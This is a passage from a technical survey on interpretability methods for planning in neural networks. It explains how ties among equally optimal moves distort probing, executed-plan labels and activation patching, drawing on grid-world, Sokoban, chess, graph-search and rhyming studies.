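Listing every optimal answer can be impractical. Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, point out that a Sudoku with 16 digits filled in can have as many as 10,000 solutions, two of which may differ in 61 of the 81 cells. Training only on puzzles with one solution is not a safe workaround. When they tested a Sudoku network trained this way, its accuracy fell from 96% on puzzles with one solution to less than 25% on puzzles with several.

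Their training methods can work with an incomplete list of solutions. The simplest one compares the network's current output with each listed solution and trains on the closest. An incomplete list is less suitable for scoring, because it would mark missing correct answers as wrong. But scoring doesn't require a list, because a program can check a Sudoku against the rules, or check a plan by carrying it out and comparing its cost with the optimal cost. The same check can be used to estimate the total probability that the model assigns to optimal plans. If a researcher samples 1,000 plans from the model and calculates the share that pass, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

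For probes and step-by-step scores, a dataset builder can store the set of optimal actions for each state instead of whole plans. An open 10 × 10 board has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners, but they use only 180 different moves from one cell to the next, so the builder only needs to mark those moves as optimal. When every action has a positive cost, following marked moves always leads to the goal at the lowest cost, and every optimal plan consists of marked moves. One backward search from the goal finds all the optimal moves.

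On a small grid, finding every optimal action takes little more computation than finding a single plan. In larger planning problems, the solver needs the exact optimal cost after every available action, which can take much longer to compute than one good plan. Toyer and colleagues had this problem in a version of Blocksworld where actions sometimes fail. Their optimal solver could not finish all the training problems in time, so they used a faster one that does not guarantee optimal solutions. The network trained on its labels reached the goal in all 30 runs of every test problem in the main comparison. An interpretability study could not rely on such labels in the same way, because they may omit some optimal actions and include suboptimal ones.

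## Should a probe predict the solver's plan or the plan the model carries out?

A label that lists every optimal move does not show which one the model will take. To find out whether the model has settled on a route, a researcher can store its activations before the first move, let it continue towards the goal, and use the moves it makes as executed-plan labels.

Probing with solver labels tests whether the activations contain the best move, while probing with executed-plan labels tests whether they contain the move the model will make. The states in the test set determine how well researchers can distinguish the two.

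| State | Optimal moves | Model's move | What a probe can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimal move, which the model takes | Right | Right | That the activations contain this move, but not whether as the best move or as the next one |
| One optimal move, which the model misses | Right | Up | Whether the activations contain the best move, the coming mistake or both |
| Two optimal moves, one of which the model takes | Right, down | Down | Whether the model has already settled on one of them |

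If every problem has one optimal plan and the model is good, the model makes the solver's move in nearly all states, as in the top row. If the model makes the optimal move 97% of the time, a probe that always predicts the optimal move matches the model's own move 97% of the time. The two kinds of label can differ when the model makes a mistake or when the state is tied, meaning that several moves are optimal but the model makes only one.

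### GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds

Arghal and colleagues used a solver to judge an agent's behaviour, but trained a probe for its plans on the agent's own moves. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and output one move. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and had six levels of wall density, from open boards to mazes without loops.

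Any optimal move counted as correct. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open boards to 66.6% in the loop-free mazes. The extra ties on open boards can't explain all of the second drop, because the chance-corrected score is 1 on open boards and 0.55 in the mazes. Divergence from a policy that chooses uniformly among optimal moves also rose with wall density. An uneven split between tied moves can't explain this rise, since the densest grids have no ties.

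The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures when they reflected or rotated the grids, swapped their rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. They conclude that the agent responds to the task rather than to incidental features of a grid.

Comparing accuracy on a grid and its transpose cannot detect a bias that only affects how the model breaks ties. A model that always goes right before down is optimal on both an open grid and its transpose, so its accuracy doesn't change. Comparing the routes would reveal the bias. If the model follows the layout of the grid, a route that begins with "right" should begin with "down" after transposition. If it begins with "right" both times, the model is biased toward moving right first.

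### Decoding ten moves at once

To look for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves from the agent's activations at three tokens, taken either just before the agent began to reason or just after it finished. The transformer predicts all ten moves at once. If it were given its earlier predictions, it might extend them by a simple rule, such as continuing in the same direction, without finding a plan in the activations.

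The training set had 3,000 runs and the test set 300. The score was prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which the first N predicted moves all match the moves the agent made. Guessing at random among four moves would score 0.25^N on average.

A two-layer decoder did best overall, predicting the first move in 41.5% of runs from activations before reasoning and in 66.5% from activations after reasoning. The later activations gave better predictions for prefixes of up to four moves, but the earlier ones were better for prefixes of five or more. A four-layer decoder was not consistently better, which suggests that the decoders were not working out routes by themselves. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about several coming moves, and that reasoning shifts the emphasis from the longer route to the immediate choice.

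### A ceiling set by ties

The baseline of 0.25^N is the accuracy expected from a probe with no information, but even a probe with all the available information can have limited accuracy. Suppose two moves are optimal at each of the next N steps, and the agent picks between them at random when it reaches each step. Each optimal sequence then has a probability of 0.5^N, and no probe can beat that on average, because the agent hasn't yet made these choices when the researcher stores the activations.

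| Number of moves (N) | Random guess (0.25^N) | Ceiling if every step is a two-way tie (0.5^N) | Two-layer decoder, before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

The decoder's accuracy for five to seven moves is above 0.5^N, so either some steps had only one optimal move or the agent's choices in ties were partly predictable. The true ceiling must therefore be higher than the table's, but it could still fall steeply with N. A low score for a long prefix may reflect ties as well as a missing long-range plan.

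For an open grid with the goal *a* columns to the right and *b* rows down, the ceiling is 0.5^m, where m is the smallest of N, *a* and *b*. The best guess finishes the shorter direction first, because every move after that is forced. If the goal is two columns right and two rows down, RRDD has only two tied choices and a probability of 25%, compared with 12.5% for RDRD. The ceiling for the whole plan is therefore 25%, rather than the 6.25% it would be if all four moves were tied choices.

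When every step is a tie between "right" and "down", a probe can reach the ceiling without finding a plan. If the activations contain only the fact that the goal is below and to the right, a random guess between the two moves at each step matches all N of the agent's moves with probability 0.5^N, which is the ceiling. That score is well above 0.25^N, but it is no evidence that the agent has chosen a route.

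The assumption that the agent decides late is plausible in this experiment. The prompt contains only the current grid, so the agent reasons afresh at every step, and the program samples its output with some randomness. A route chosen in the reasoning for the first move can influence the third move only through the agent's new position. The first activations can still predict the third move if the agent breaks ties consistently.

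Ties might also explain part of the gain from 41.5% to 66.5% on the first move. If the agent breaks a tie while it reasons, only the activations after reasoning can contain the result. Ties do not explain why the earlier activations do better from five moves on, because knowing the first move should make longer sequences easier to predict. The shift of emphasis that Arghal and colleagues propose would explain it, but so might chance. With 300 test runs, 7.3% is at most about 22 correct predictions. The target sequences also averaged only 4.93 moves, so the scores for longer prefixes depend heavily on a minority of longer runs.

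This account is an inference from arithmetic, and breaking down the results by number of ties would test it. If ties cause the decline, prefix accuracy should roughly halve with each additional two-way tie and stay high on problems without ties. If the agent lacks a long-range plan, accuracy should fall with N even on problems without ties. The problems compared need to be of similar difficulty, because the loop-free mazes also produce the most mistakes.

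Researchers should count the ties in the whole problem, not just those along the route the agent took. In the example above, a probe that always predicts RRDD is right 25% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy. The agent's route has two tied steps (RRDD or DDRR) in half the runs and three in the other half. Grouping runs by that count would give the probe 50% accuracy in the first group and 0% in the second, although the problem is the same in both.

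### A useless key on one of two routes

Ties between optimal plans can also help researchers test what influences an agent. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two optimal routes and placed a key on one of them, which was useless because there was no door. Both routes are optimal with or without the key, so researchers can tell whether it attracts the agent only from the agent's own moves.

The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A fair coin would rarely give so high a share in about 100 runs. In a different layout, where the key was also useless but the grid was not built around two equal routes, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. The grids differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they illustrate why ties make a sensitive test. A preference too weak to make an agent take a longer route can still decide between two equal ones. If a problem has only one optimal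 plan, a preference for something off the route shows up only when it causes a mistake.

The 67.3% could reflect a preference for the route's direction or its place in the prompt rather than attraction to the key. The researchers ran the same grids without the key, but they do not report how often the agent took the corresponding route in those runs. They report that the cells visited with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average, and they attribute the difference to the key. But two runs without a key could differ just as much, since each can take either route.

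Moving the key between the routes would show whether it affects the agent's choice. If the agent ignores keys but takes the upper route 67% of the time, it will pick up the key in 67% of runs when the key is on the upper route and 33% when it is on the lower one, an average of 50%. An average above 50% over both placements would mean that the agent is more likely to take a route when the key is on it. A probe trained on the agent's choice could then test whether this preference is already present in the activations before the first move.

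### A plan laid out on the board

Executed-plan labels can be attached to the squares of a board instead of listed as a sequence of moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent was a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it plays, and it had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. Each square has two labels: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. If the event never happens again in the episode, the label is "never". The researchers can therefore assign the labels only after the agent finishes the episode.

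The probe for each square used only the network's 32 activations at that square. For box pushes, a probe on the second layer had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. A linear probe on the board, given the square and its eight neighbours as input, scored between 0.40 and 0.42. The network had therefore computed something about its future pushes that is not easy to read off the nearby squares.

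Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses this information. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each probe had learned a direction in activation space for each label. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

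| Intervention | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent's own route | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| Changing the route of a box | 56–81%, depending on the layer | 4–32% |

These results are much stronger evidence of a plan than the probe scores alone, because changing the supposed plan changed what the agent did. The effect was also easy to see because the routes differed in length. If they had been equally long, the agent might have taken the second one anyway.

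Probes did much worse with time-ordered labels. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board, even though they used the activations for the whole board. The researchers conclude that the agent does not plan by storing a timed list of actions. A model can evidently have a plan that a step-by-step decoder mostly fails to detect, which is another possible reason for low prefix accuracy in a language model.

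### What the network does before it chooses

An executed-plan label records which plan the model chose, but the probe may read the activations before the model has chosen. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network with a similar design represents its plan about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced how this network handles a tie. They built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down.

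At first, the activations for both routes were about equally strong. Connections between the two directions let each suppress the other, so the slightly stronger route soon took over. When the researchers set these connections to zero, both routes stayed active. The connections are also biased towards "down", which breaks the tie.

A probe that reads the activations early in this process and finds both routes is correct about the network. But executed-plan labels mark the squares on the unused route as "never", which lowers the probe's score. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes' F1 scores rose during the wait, which they interpret as the plan getting better. With these labels, the scores would also rise if the network merely settled on one of two equally good routes. The agent's training provides better evidence of improvement, because versions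 with higher probe scores also tended to solve more additional levels when they had time to wait.

Language models may also keep information about a route they do not take. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs with two correct paths and a decoy, none of which shared intermediate nodes. They compressed the activations for the prompt into short codes and measured how much information these contained about each path. When the models answered correctly, the codes contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy, six to eight times as much for short paths and 1.5 to 1.8 times as much for long ones.

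A probe trained only on the path taken would not measure information about the unused correct path. Comparing the unused path with the decoy does not show whether the model had already chosen between the two correct paths, because the result would be the same either way. A researcher would also need to measure information about the path taken. If there were no more of it than there was about the unused path, the model had probably not chosen yet.

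### Habit, noise and bad plans

With executed-plan labels, a probe can score well by reading out a habit. If a model always goes down first on an open grid, a single bit is enough to predict its first move, just as with labels from a fixed rule. Some definitions of planning do not exclude such habits. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning at a given scale if its activations contain information about content at that scale before the model generates it. A habit meets this definition whenever it makes the coming moves predictable.

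A good baseline accounts for the model's simplest habits. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict later tokens in a model's own text and compares them with a baseline that uses only how often each token appears. For a grid, the equivalent baseline uses the frequency of each move. Training the same kind of probe on the raw grid, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board, gives a baseline that also accounts for habits that depend on where the goal is.

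A probe can use activations that correlate with the agent's moves but do not cause them, so interventions provide a further check. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations they had identified as the agent's movement plan, and the agent took a different move in 53.2% of cases. Adding directions from earlier probes for the agent's movement changed the move in only 20.7%.

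Sampling noise is a separate problem. If the model's output is partly random, a single run records only one of several plans it might have carried out. Always taking the most likely token, as in *Where's the Plan?*, removes the randomness but also turns a 51–49 preference into a label that looks certain. Researchers can keep that information by running the model many times on each problem and training the probe on how often each sequence occurs. The share of the most common sequence then estimates the highest score a probe could reach.

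That estimate is too high when there are few runs. If a model chooses evenly between two moves, the more common one accounts for 62% of ten runs on average, although the ceiling is 50%. The researcher can avoid this by using half the runs to find the most common sequence and the other half to measure how often it occurs.

Even a perfect probe for executed plans cannot show that a plan is good, since it would predict a walk into a wall as accurately as a shortest path. Researchers can solve this by training one probe on the set of optimal moves and another on the model's own moves, using the same activations, and comparing the probes where the labels differ. When the model is about to make a mistake, the comparison shows whether the activations also contain the better move. When two moves are equally good, the first probe shows whether the model represents both, and the second shows whether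 it has chosen one.

A suboptimal move can also be optimal given the agent's inaccurate representation of the grid. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct the grid from the agent's activations, then ran the solver on the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

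Ties may inflate this figure, since here too they make a random guess more likely to match. The share was 88.4% on sparsely walled grids, where ties are common, and 37.4% in the loop-free mazes. Scoring randomly chosen wrong moves against the same reconstructed maps would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

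## How do ties mislead activation patching and other attribution methods?

Activation patching trains no probe, but gold labels still matter when the researcher chooses which two answers to compare. If several moves are optimal, the comparison can miss a component that the model needs for planning, or give a large score to one that only chooses between equally good routes.

### Three runs and one number

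*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares three runs: one on a clean input, one on an altered input with a different answer, and one on the altered input with a component's activation copied from the clean run.

Let r be the recorded answer to the clean input, r′ the recorded answer to the altered input, and z(m) the model's logit for move m. The logit difference is LD = z(r) − z(r′), and the effect of the patch is

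(LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_clean − LD_altered).

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means it changed nothing. Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure over the probability of r, partly because the measure doesn't change when a component raises both answers equally.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) states that the measure assumes the logit difference is positive on the clean input and negative on the altered one when a circuit (a group of components that together produce a behaviour) works correctly. This makes sense if r is right on the clean input and wrong on the altered one, and the reverse is true of r′. Random tie-breaking can violate this condition. For example, "right" and "down" may both be optimal first moves on two grids, with one grid labelled "right" and the other "down". There is then no reason for the logit difference to change sign. Even when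 the two labels meet the condition, another move may be correct on both inputs.

### A planner that shows almost no effect

Suppose the agent stands in the middle of the top row of an open grid. On the clean input, the goal is two columns to the right and two rows down, so right and down are optimal, and the label is "right". On the altered input, the goal is two columns to the left and two rows down, so left and down are optimal, and the label is "left". The model answers "down" both times, with these logits:

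| Input | Right | Down | Left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.1 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

Even replacing every activation would change the logit difference by only 0.4. A researcher might conclude that the model ignores the goal's position, although it may have planned the whole route DDRR on the clean input and DDLL on the altered one.

Dividing by a number as small as 0.4 also magnifies noise. If patching an irrelevant component happens to shift the logit difference by 0.1, its effect is 25%. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of models that read bar charts, reports that no sample had a denominator below 0.000001. That check guards against division by zero, but a denominator of 0.4 would pass it. Reporting the denominators would reveal the problem.

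The failure depends on how the model treats the optimal move it does not take. If the logit for "right" were 6 on the clean input and −1 on the altered one, the logit difference would change a lot even though the answer stayed "down". In the Sokoban network, the stronger direction suppresses the unused one, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four more networks they trained from different random starts.

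A researcher could also score whole plans, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores complete answers, by adding up the log probabilities of the tokens, each given the earlier tokens. This would not help if the researcher compared the labels RRDD and LLDD, because a model that always finishes its downward moves first gives a low probability to both horizontal moves in either plan and a high probability to the downward moves that follow. Comparing the model's own plans, DDRR and DDLL, reveals the effect. The first two moves are the same, so their log probabilities cancel out, and at the third move the model strongly prefers right on one input and left on the other.

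### A component that only chooses the route

The opposite error occurs when a component has a large effect on the label but none on the quality of the plan. Suppose right and down are both optimal, the label is "right", and disabling one component swaps their logits:

| Model | Right | Down | Left | Up | Matches the label | Move is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
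| Component disabled | 4 | 6 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The canonical score, which accepts only the label, falls from 1 to 0, so the component looks necessary for planning. The set-based score, which accepts any optimal move, stays at 1, as if the component did nothing. Together, the scores show that the component affects which optimal move the model makes, but that the model can find an optimal move without it. If both scores had fallen, the component would have been necessary for an optimal move in this state.

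Given the two scores, the component might select between routes that other parts of the network have found, or it might find the right-hand route itself while another component finds the downward one. In the second case, either component is enough for a correct output, so disabling one leaves the output correct. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares this kind of redundancy to an OR gate. A researcher can tell the explanations apart by disabling the component in states where only "right" is optimal. The model should make mistakes there if the component finds right-hand routes, but not if it only selects between routes.

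The set-based score also needs to cover the whole plan. In an earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues put their Sokoban agent in a level with two equally good paths. The agent took three steps to the right, went back to the start and then took the path on the left. Its first move was optimal, but turning back made the whole route suboptimal. A component that keeps an agent on one route can therefore be necessary for an optimal plan, even if it only selects between equally good routes.

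### Pairs with no optimal move in common

One remedy is to choose the two inputs so that no move is optimal on both. If A is the optimal-action set of the clean input and B that of the altered input, the condition is

A ∩ B = ∅.

For example, the goal could be below and to the right of the agent on the clean input, and above and to the left on the altered one. The sets of optimal moves are then {right, down} and {left, up}. A model that plans well has to change its answer, whichever optimal move it picks.

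The number of such pairs depends on where the agent starts. On an open 9 × 9 board with the agent in the centre, there are 80 possible goals and 3,160 pairs of goals. In 1,120 of these pairs, or 35%, the sets do not overlap. With the agent in the corner of a 10 × 10 board, only 81 of 4,851 pairs qualify, or 1.7%. In all 81, one goal is in the agent's row and the other in its column, so both optimal paths are straight lines and neither problem has a tie.

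Non-overlapping pairs also tend to differ in more ways. Moving the goal from lower right to upper left changes both its row and its column, so patching may find components that track either one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes in exploratory work because such changes narrow down what each component tracks.

### Comparing two sets of moves

Choosing non-overlapping pairs is not enough if the metric still compares single labels. Suppose the labels are "right" and "left", but the model goes down on the clean input and up on the altered one:

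| Input | Right | Down | Left | Up | Right minus left | Set contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Altered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −6.7 |

The logit difference is 0 on both inputs, although the model has completely changed its answer. The last column uses a log-sum-exp contrast between the two sets:

M = log Σ exp z(a) − log Σ exp z(b),

where the first sum runs over the moves a in A and the second over the moves b in B. M is the logarithm of the model's total probability on A divided by its total probability on B. If each set contains one move, M is the ordinary logit difference.

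Researchers have used set-based measures outside planning. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) has the model complete a range of years, where any sufficiently late year is valid, and compares the total probability of the valid years with that of the invalid ones. Logits have an advantage over probabilities for patching. Zhang and Nanda found that when the altered input already makes the correct answer very unlikely, its probability has little room to fall, so a probability-based metric can miss components that work against that answer.

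The set contrast does not work for overlapping pairs. In the example where the model answered "down" both times, "down" dominates both sums, so M is nearly 0 on both inputs. Removing "down" from both sets leaves "right" minus "left", the measure that already failed.

The set contrast also misses a component that only selects between optimal moves, because swapping the logits for "right" and "down" leaves M unchanged. The difference z(right) − z(down) detects it.

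A patch that damages the model can look partly successful. If it disrupts the model so badly that all four moves get the same logit, M rises from −6.7 to 0, which counts as an effect of 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about the same problem with the ordinary logit difference and advise checking the individual answers. If A and B have different sizes, equal logits give M = log(|A|/|B|) instead of 0.

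### The gradient shortcut

Patching every component separately takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. *Conversations* (2025) gives the formula for one activation:

estimated effect = (clean activation − altered activation) × gradient of the metric on the altered input.

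Attribution patching uses the gradient of the metric, so any problem with the labels also affects its results. A logit difference between "right" and "left" gives no direct credit for raising the logit of "down".

The set contrast credits all the optimal moves but makes the estimate less accurate. Its gradient weights each move in A by that move's share of A's probability on the altered input. In the table above, "right" has 73% of that probability and "down" has 27%, although the model will choose "down" once its clean activations are restored. If the logits changed in proportion to the activations, restoring everything would raise the logit for "down" by 8. The estimate for the first term of M would be 0.27 × 8 = 2.2, while the true increase is 6.7. The estimate for the second term errs in the opposite direction, which cancels part of the error. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language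 Model Generalization* uses a more accurate variant, integrated gradients, which averages gradients from several points between the two inputs. Researchers can also patch the highest-scoring components directly to check their estimated effects.

### Attribution to the model's own answer

A third remedy dispenses with the solver's labels. Let ŷ be the model's most likely move on the clean input and ŷ′ its most likely move on the altered one. The metric is

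M_own = z(ŷ) − z(ŷ′).

Patching with M_own can detect any component that contributes to the difference between the model's two choices, including selectors, habits and the causes of mistakes. It cannot show whether a choice was good, so a solver still has to check that. If the model gives the same answer to both inputs, M_own is always 0, and the researcher needs a different pair of inputs or a later move where the two plans diverge.

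*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a label-based score can miss large differences between a circuit and the full model. They tested a published circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The circuit recovered 95.6% of the model's performance, measured by average logit difference. But when the full model chose the wrong name, the circuit made the same choice only 15.2% of the time.

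The researchers then searched for attention heads the circuit had omitted and added 63 pairs of a head and a token position. On new sentences, the circuit's agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had therefore left out components that influence the model's output.

Each of these sentences has only one correct name, so the study provides no direct evidence about ties. But under canonical labels, an optimal move that differs from the label is indistinguishable from an error, and a circuit chosen for its score on the labels could fail to reproduce that move. A planning study can check for this by reporting agreement between circuit and model separately for labelled moves, other optimal moves and suboptimal moves.

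### When averages cancel

Patching studies usually average effects over many problems, and ties can make a real effect cancel out. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit for "down" whenever right and down are both optimal. If the metric is the label's logit minus the other optimal move's logit, the component contributes +2 when the label is "down" and −2 when it is "right". If the label is picked at random from the two moves, the average is 0. If ties are broken by the rule "right before down", the average is −2 and the component seems to harm planning. With "down before right", the average is +2.

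Measuring "down" minus "right" in every problem, regardless of the label, gives the correct answer of +2. If a component favours different moves in different problems, the researcher can average the absolute values of the effects. Random noise also produces a positive average this way, so the researcher needs to compare the result with that of randomly chosen components.

Averaging over all pairs can also understate a component's effect. If the model answers "down" both times on 80% of the pairs, as in the first example, a component that fully restores the clean behaviour on the other 20% may have an average effect of only about 20%.

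### Chess positions with two good moves

Chess provides the closest experimental evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines Leela, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The paper measures the change in the log odds of the best move, where the odds are the move's probability divided by the combined probability of all other moves. Replacing the activations on the square where the player's second move would land caused an unusually large drop in the log odds of the correct first move. This suggests that Leela uses information about its own later move. Each puzzle had a single winning move, so the choice of label was not a problem.

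*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play, A and B. Leela gave each line a probability of about one half. Replacing the activations on the landing square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Disrupting the landing square of B's later move often had the same effect. Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines.

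A set-based score that added the probabilities of A and B would not change when probability shifted from one to the other. A score based on a randomly chosen label would mix increases with decreases. Cruz avoided both problems by fixing one line as A and plotting the effect of each square separately.

The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line. Cruz attributes the difference largely to the split in probability between moves. Reducing a move's probability from 95% to 5% lowers its log odds by 5.9, but reducing it from 50% to 5% lowers them by only 2.9. A smaller effect in a tied position is therefore not evidence of less planning. Cruz chose positions where Leela had no strong preference, but in other ties a model may always choose the same one of two equally good moves.

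### Search in graphs with many valid paths

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, avoided a contrast between labels altogether. They trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The prompt lists the edges, a start and a goal, and the model names the next node on a path between them. The researchers used three kinds of graph:

- In the naive distribution, the program puts the nodes in order and gives each one between one and four randomly chosen parents from earlier in the order, or fewer if not enough are available. The goal is usually only one or two steps of search away.
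- The star distribution consists of star graphs like those that Xu and colleagues used.
- In the balanced distribution, the program builds a chain of a chosen length from start to goal and adds wrong branches that are at least as long. It then adds a chain that leads into the start, and further nodes with random connections. These additions prevent the model from relying on simple clues such as the number of edges at a node.

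The program shuffles the node numbers at the end, so they give no information about the route. When a graph has several paths from start to goal, the program draws one uniformly at random and takes the training label from it. In testing, any next node on a path to the goal counts as correct.

Any path to the goal solves the task, whatever its length. Suppose one neighbour of the start leads to the goal by a single short path and another by three long ones. Both neighbours are correct, and the label is the second neighbour three times out of four. The model has to identify which neighbours lead to the goal, but it doesn't have to compare path lengths.

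A six-layer model trained on 883 million balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph. A model trained on naive graphs did poorly when the goal was further away, because its training set contained few such problems.

Saparov and colleagues looked for the mechanism by changing one attention weight at a time, setting it to zero or to a large value. They marked a weight as important if the change lowered the logit of the model's own prediction by more than 0.4. For earlier layers, they also marked weights that affected the important weights in the last layer. They then replaced node numbers and removed position information to find which parts of the prompt each important weight depended on. Finally, they linked the weights into a diagram of the computation for that input.

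The diagrams pointed to an algorithm that the researchers call path-merging. At each node's token, the model stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, or a set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, the model merges this set with the one stored at a node near the set's edge. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the model can work out that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can double with every layer. By contrast, Brinkmann and colleagues' model climbs one edge per layer, a mechanism they confirmed by causal scrubbing on trees.

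Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 inputs for each model and found path-merging on almost all of them in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. The merges were often smaller than they could have been. Information flowed mostly backwards from the goal in one model and in a mixture of directions in another.

The random labels could influence what the model learned, but they could not distort the attribution scores, which did not use them. However, measuring only one answer's logit cannot distinguish a component that raises the logits of all valid next nodes from one that favours the node the model chose. Measuring the other valid nodes' logits too would separate finding the paths from choosing one. The finding also does not show how a transformer picks the shortest of several paths, since knowing which nodes were reachable was enough for this task.

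### Rhymes as sets of acceptable answers

Set-based scores are also useful outside planning problems, for example in rhyming couplets, where many words can complete a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, combined probes with patching at the line break between the two lines. In many models, the probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, and they were more accurate in larger models. For patching, the researchers paired first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and counted a patch as successful if the second line rhymed with the other first line's ending. Because the two rhyme families act as non-overlapping sets, the researchers did not have to guess which word the model would choose.

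Patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. At the best layer, it switched the rhyme in 63% of samples, and five attention heads accounted for most of this effect. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, even where a probe could read the rhyme from the line break. Replacing the last word's activations with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the other rhyme, so general damage does not explain the successful switches. The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%.

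The choice of measure also affects what counts as planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing rhyme features in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters altered the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling did. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that similar interventions in five Qwen3 setups changed probabilities by at most about 0.001, which is detectable but too small to change the text.

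## How can a researcher test whether the labels produced the finding?

Three research groups trained small transformers to find paths in graphs, and each found a different mechanism. Brinkmann and colleagues found backward chaining, which traces the path from the goal one edge at a time. Saparov and colleagues found path-merging, which joins sets of reachable nodes. Cohen and colleagues found distances between edges that resemble spectral coordinates. The groups labelled their problems differently, but their experiments also differed in many other ways.

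| | Backward chaining | Path-merging | Spectral distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The only path | One valid path, drawn at random | One shortest path, from a software library |
| Graphs | Binary trees with 16 nodes | Directed graphs without cycles, up to 41 nodes | Undirected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Each token attends to | Earlier tokens | All tokens | Earlier tokens |
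| Task | Output the whole path | Name the next node on any path | Output a whole shortest path |
| Training examples | 150,000 | 883 million | About 1 million |

The models' depth alone could explain the third result. Backward chaining climbs one edge in each layer after the first, so a two-layer model could climb only one edge. Some of Cohen and colleagues' shortest paths have many more edges, so their models needed another method regardless of the labels.

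The shape of a tree also favours working backwards, as in Yang and colleagues' proof. The attention mask matters too, because if tokens can attend only to earlier ones, an edge's token cannot collect information about edges listed later. Saparov and colleagues' prompts list edges in random order, so they let every token attend to every other.

A hackathon report, *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (2023), comes closer to a fair comparison. Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues trained one six-layer model on trees and another on strongly connected graphs, where every node can reach every other and several paths may lead to the goal. In both models, one attention head copied the goal, and heads in the next two layers stepped back one and two edges from it. This suggests that backtracking can develop even when paths are not unique. However, the second model had four heads per layer instead of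 one, and the evidence for its mechanism comes from attention patterns, with no patching. The report gives no rule for choosing between equally short paths.

### Random walks and shortest paths on a 4 × 4 grid

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, used the GPT-2 small architecture for every model. Their grids had 16 cells with random two-letter names. The "Foraging" model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The "SP-Hamiltonian" model read a walk that visits every cell exactly once, then had to output a shortest path between two cells. They made a third model by fine-tuning the SP-Hamiltonian model on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

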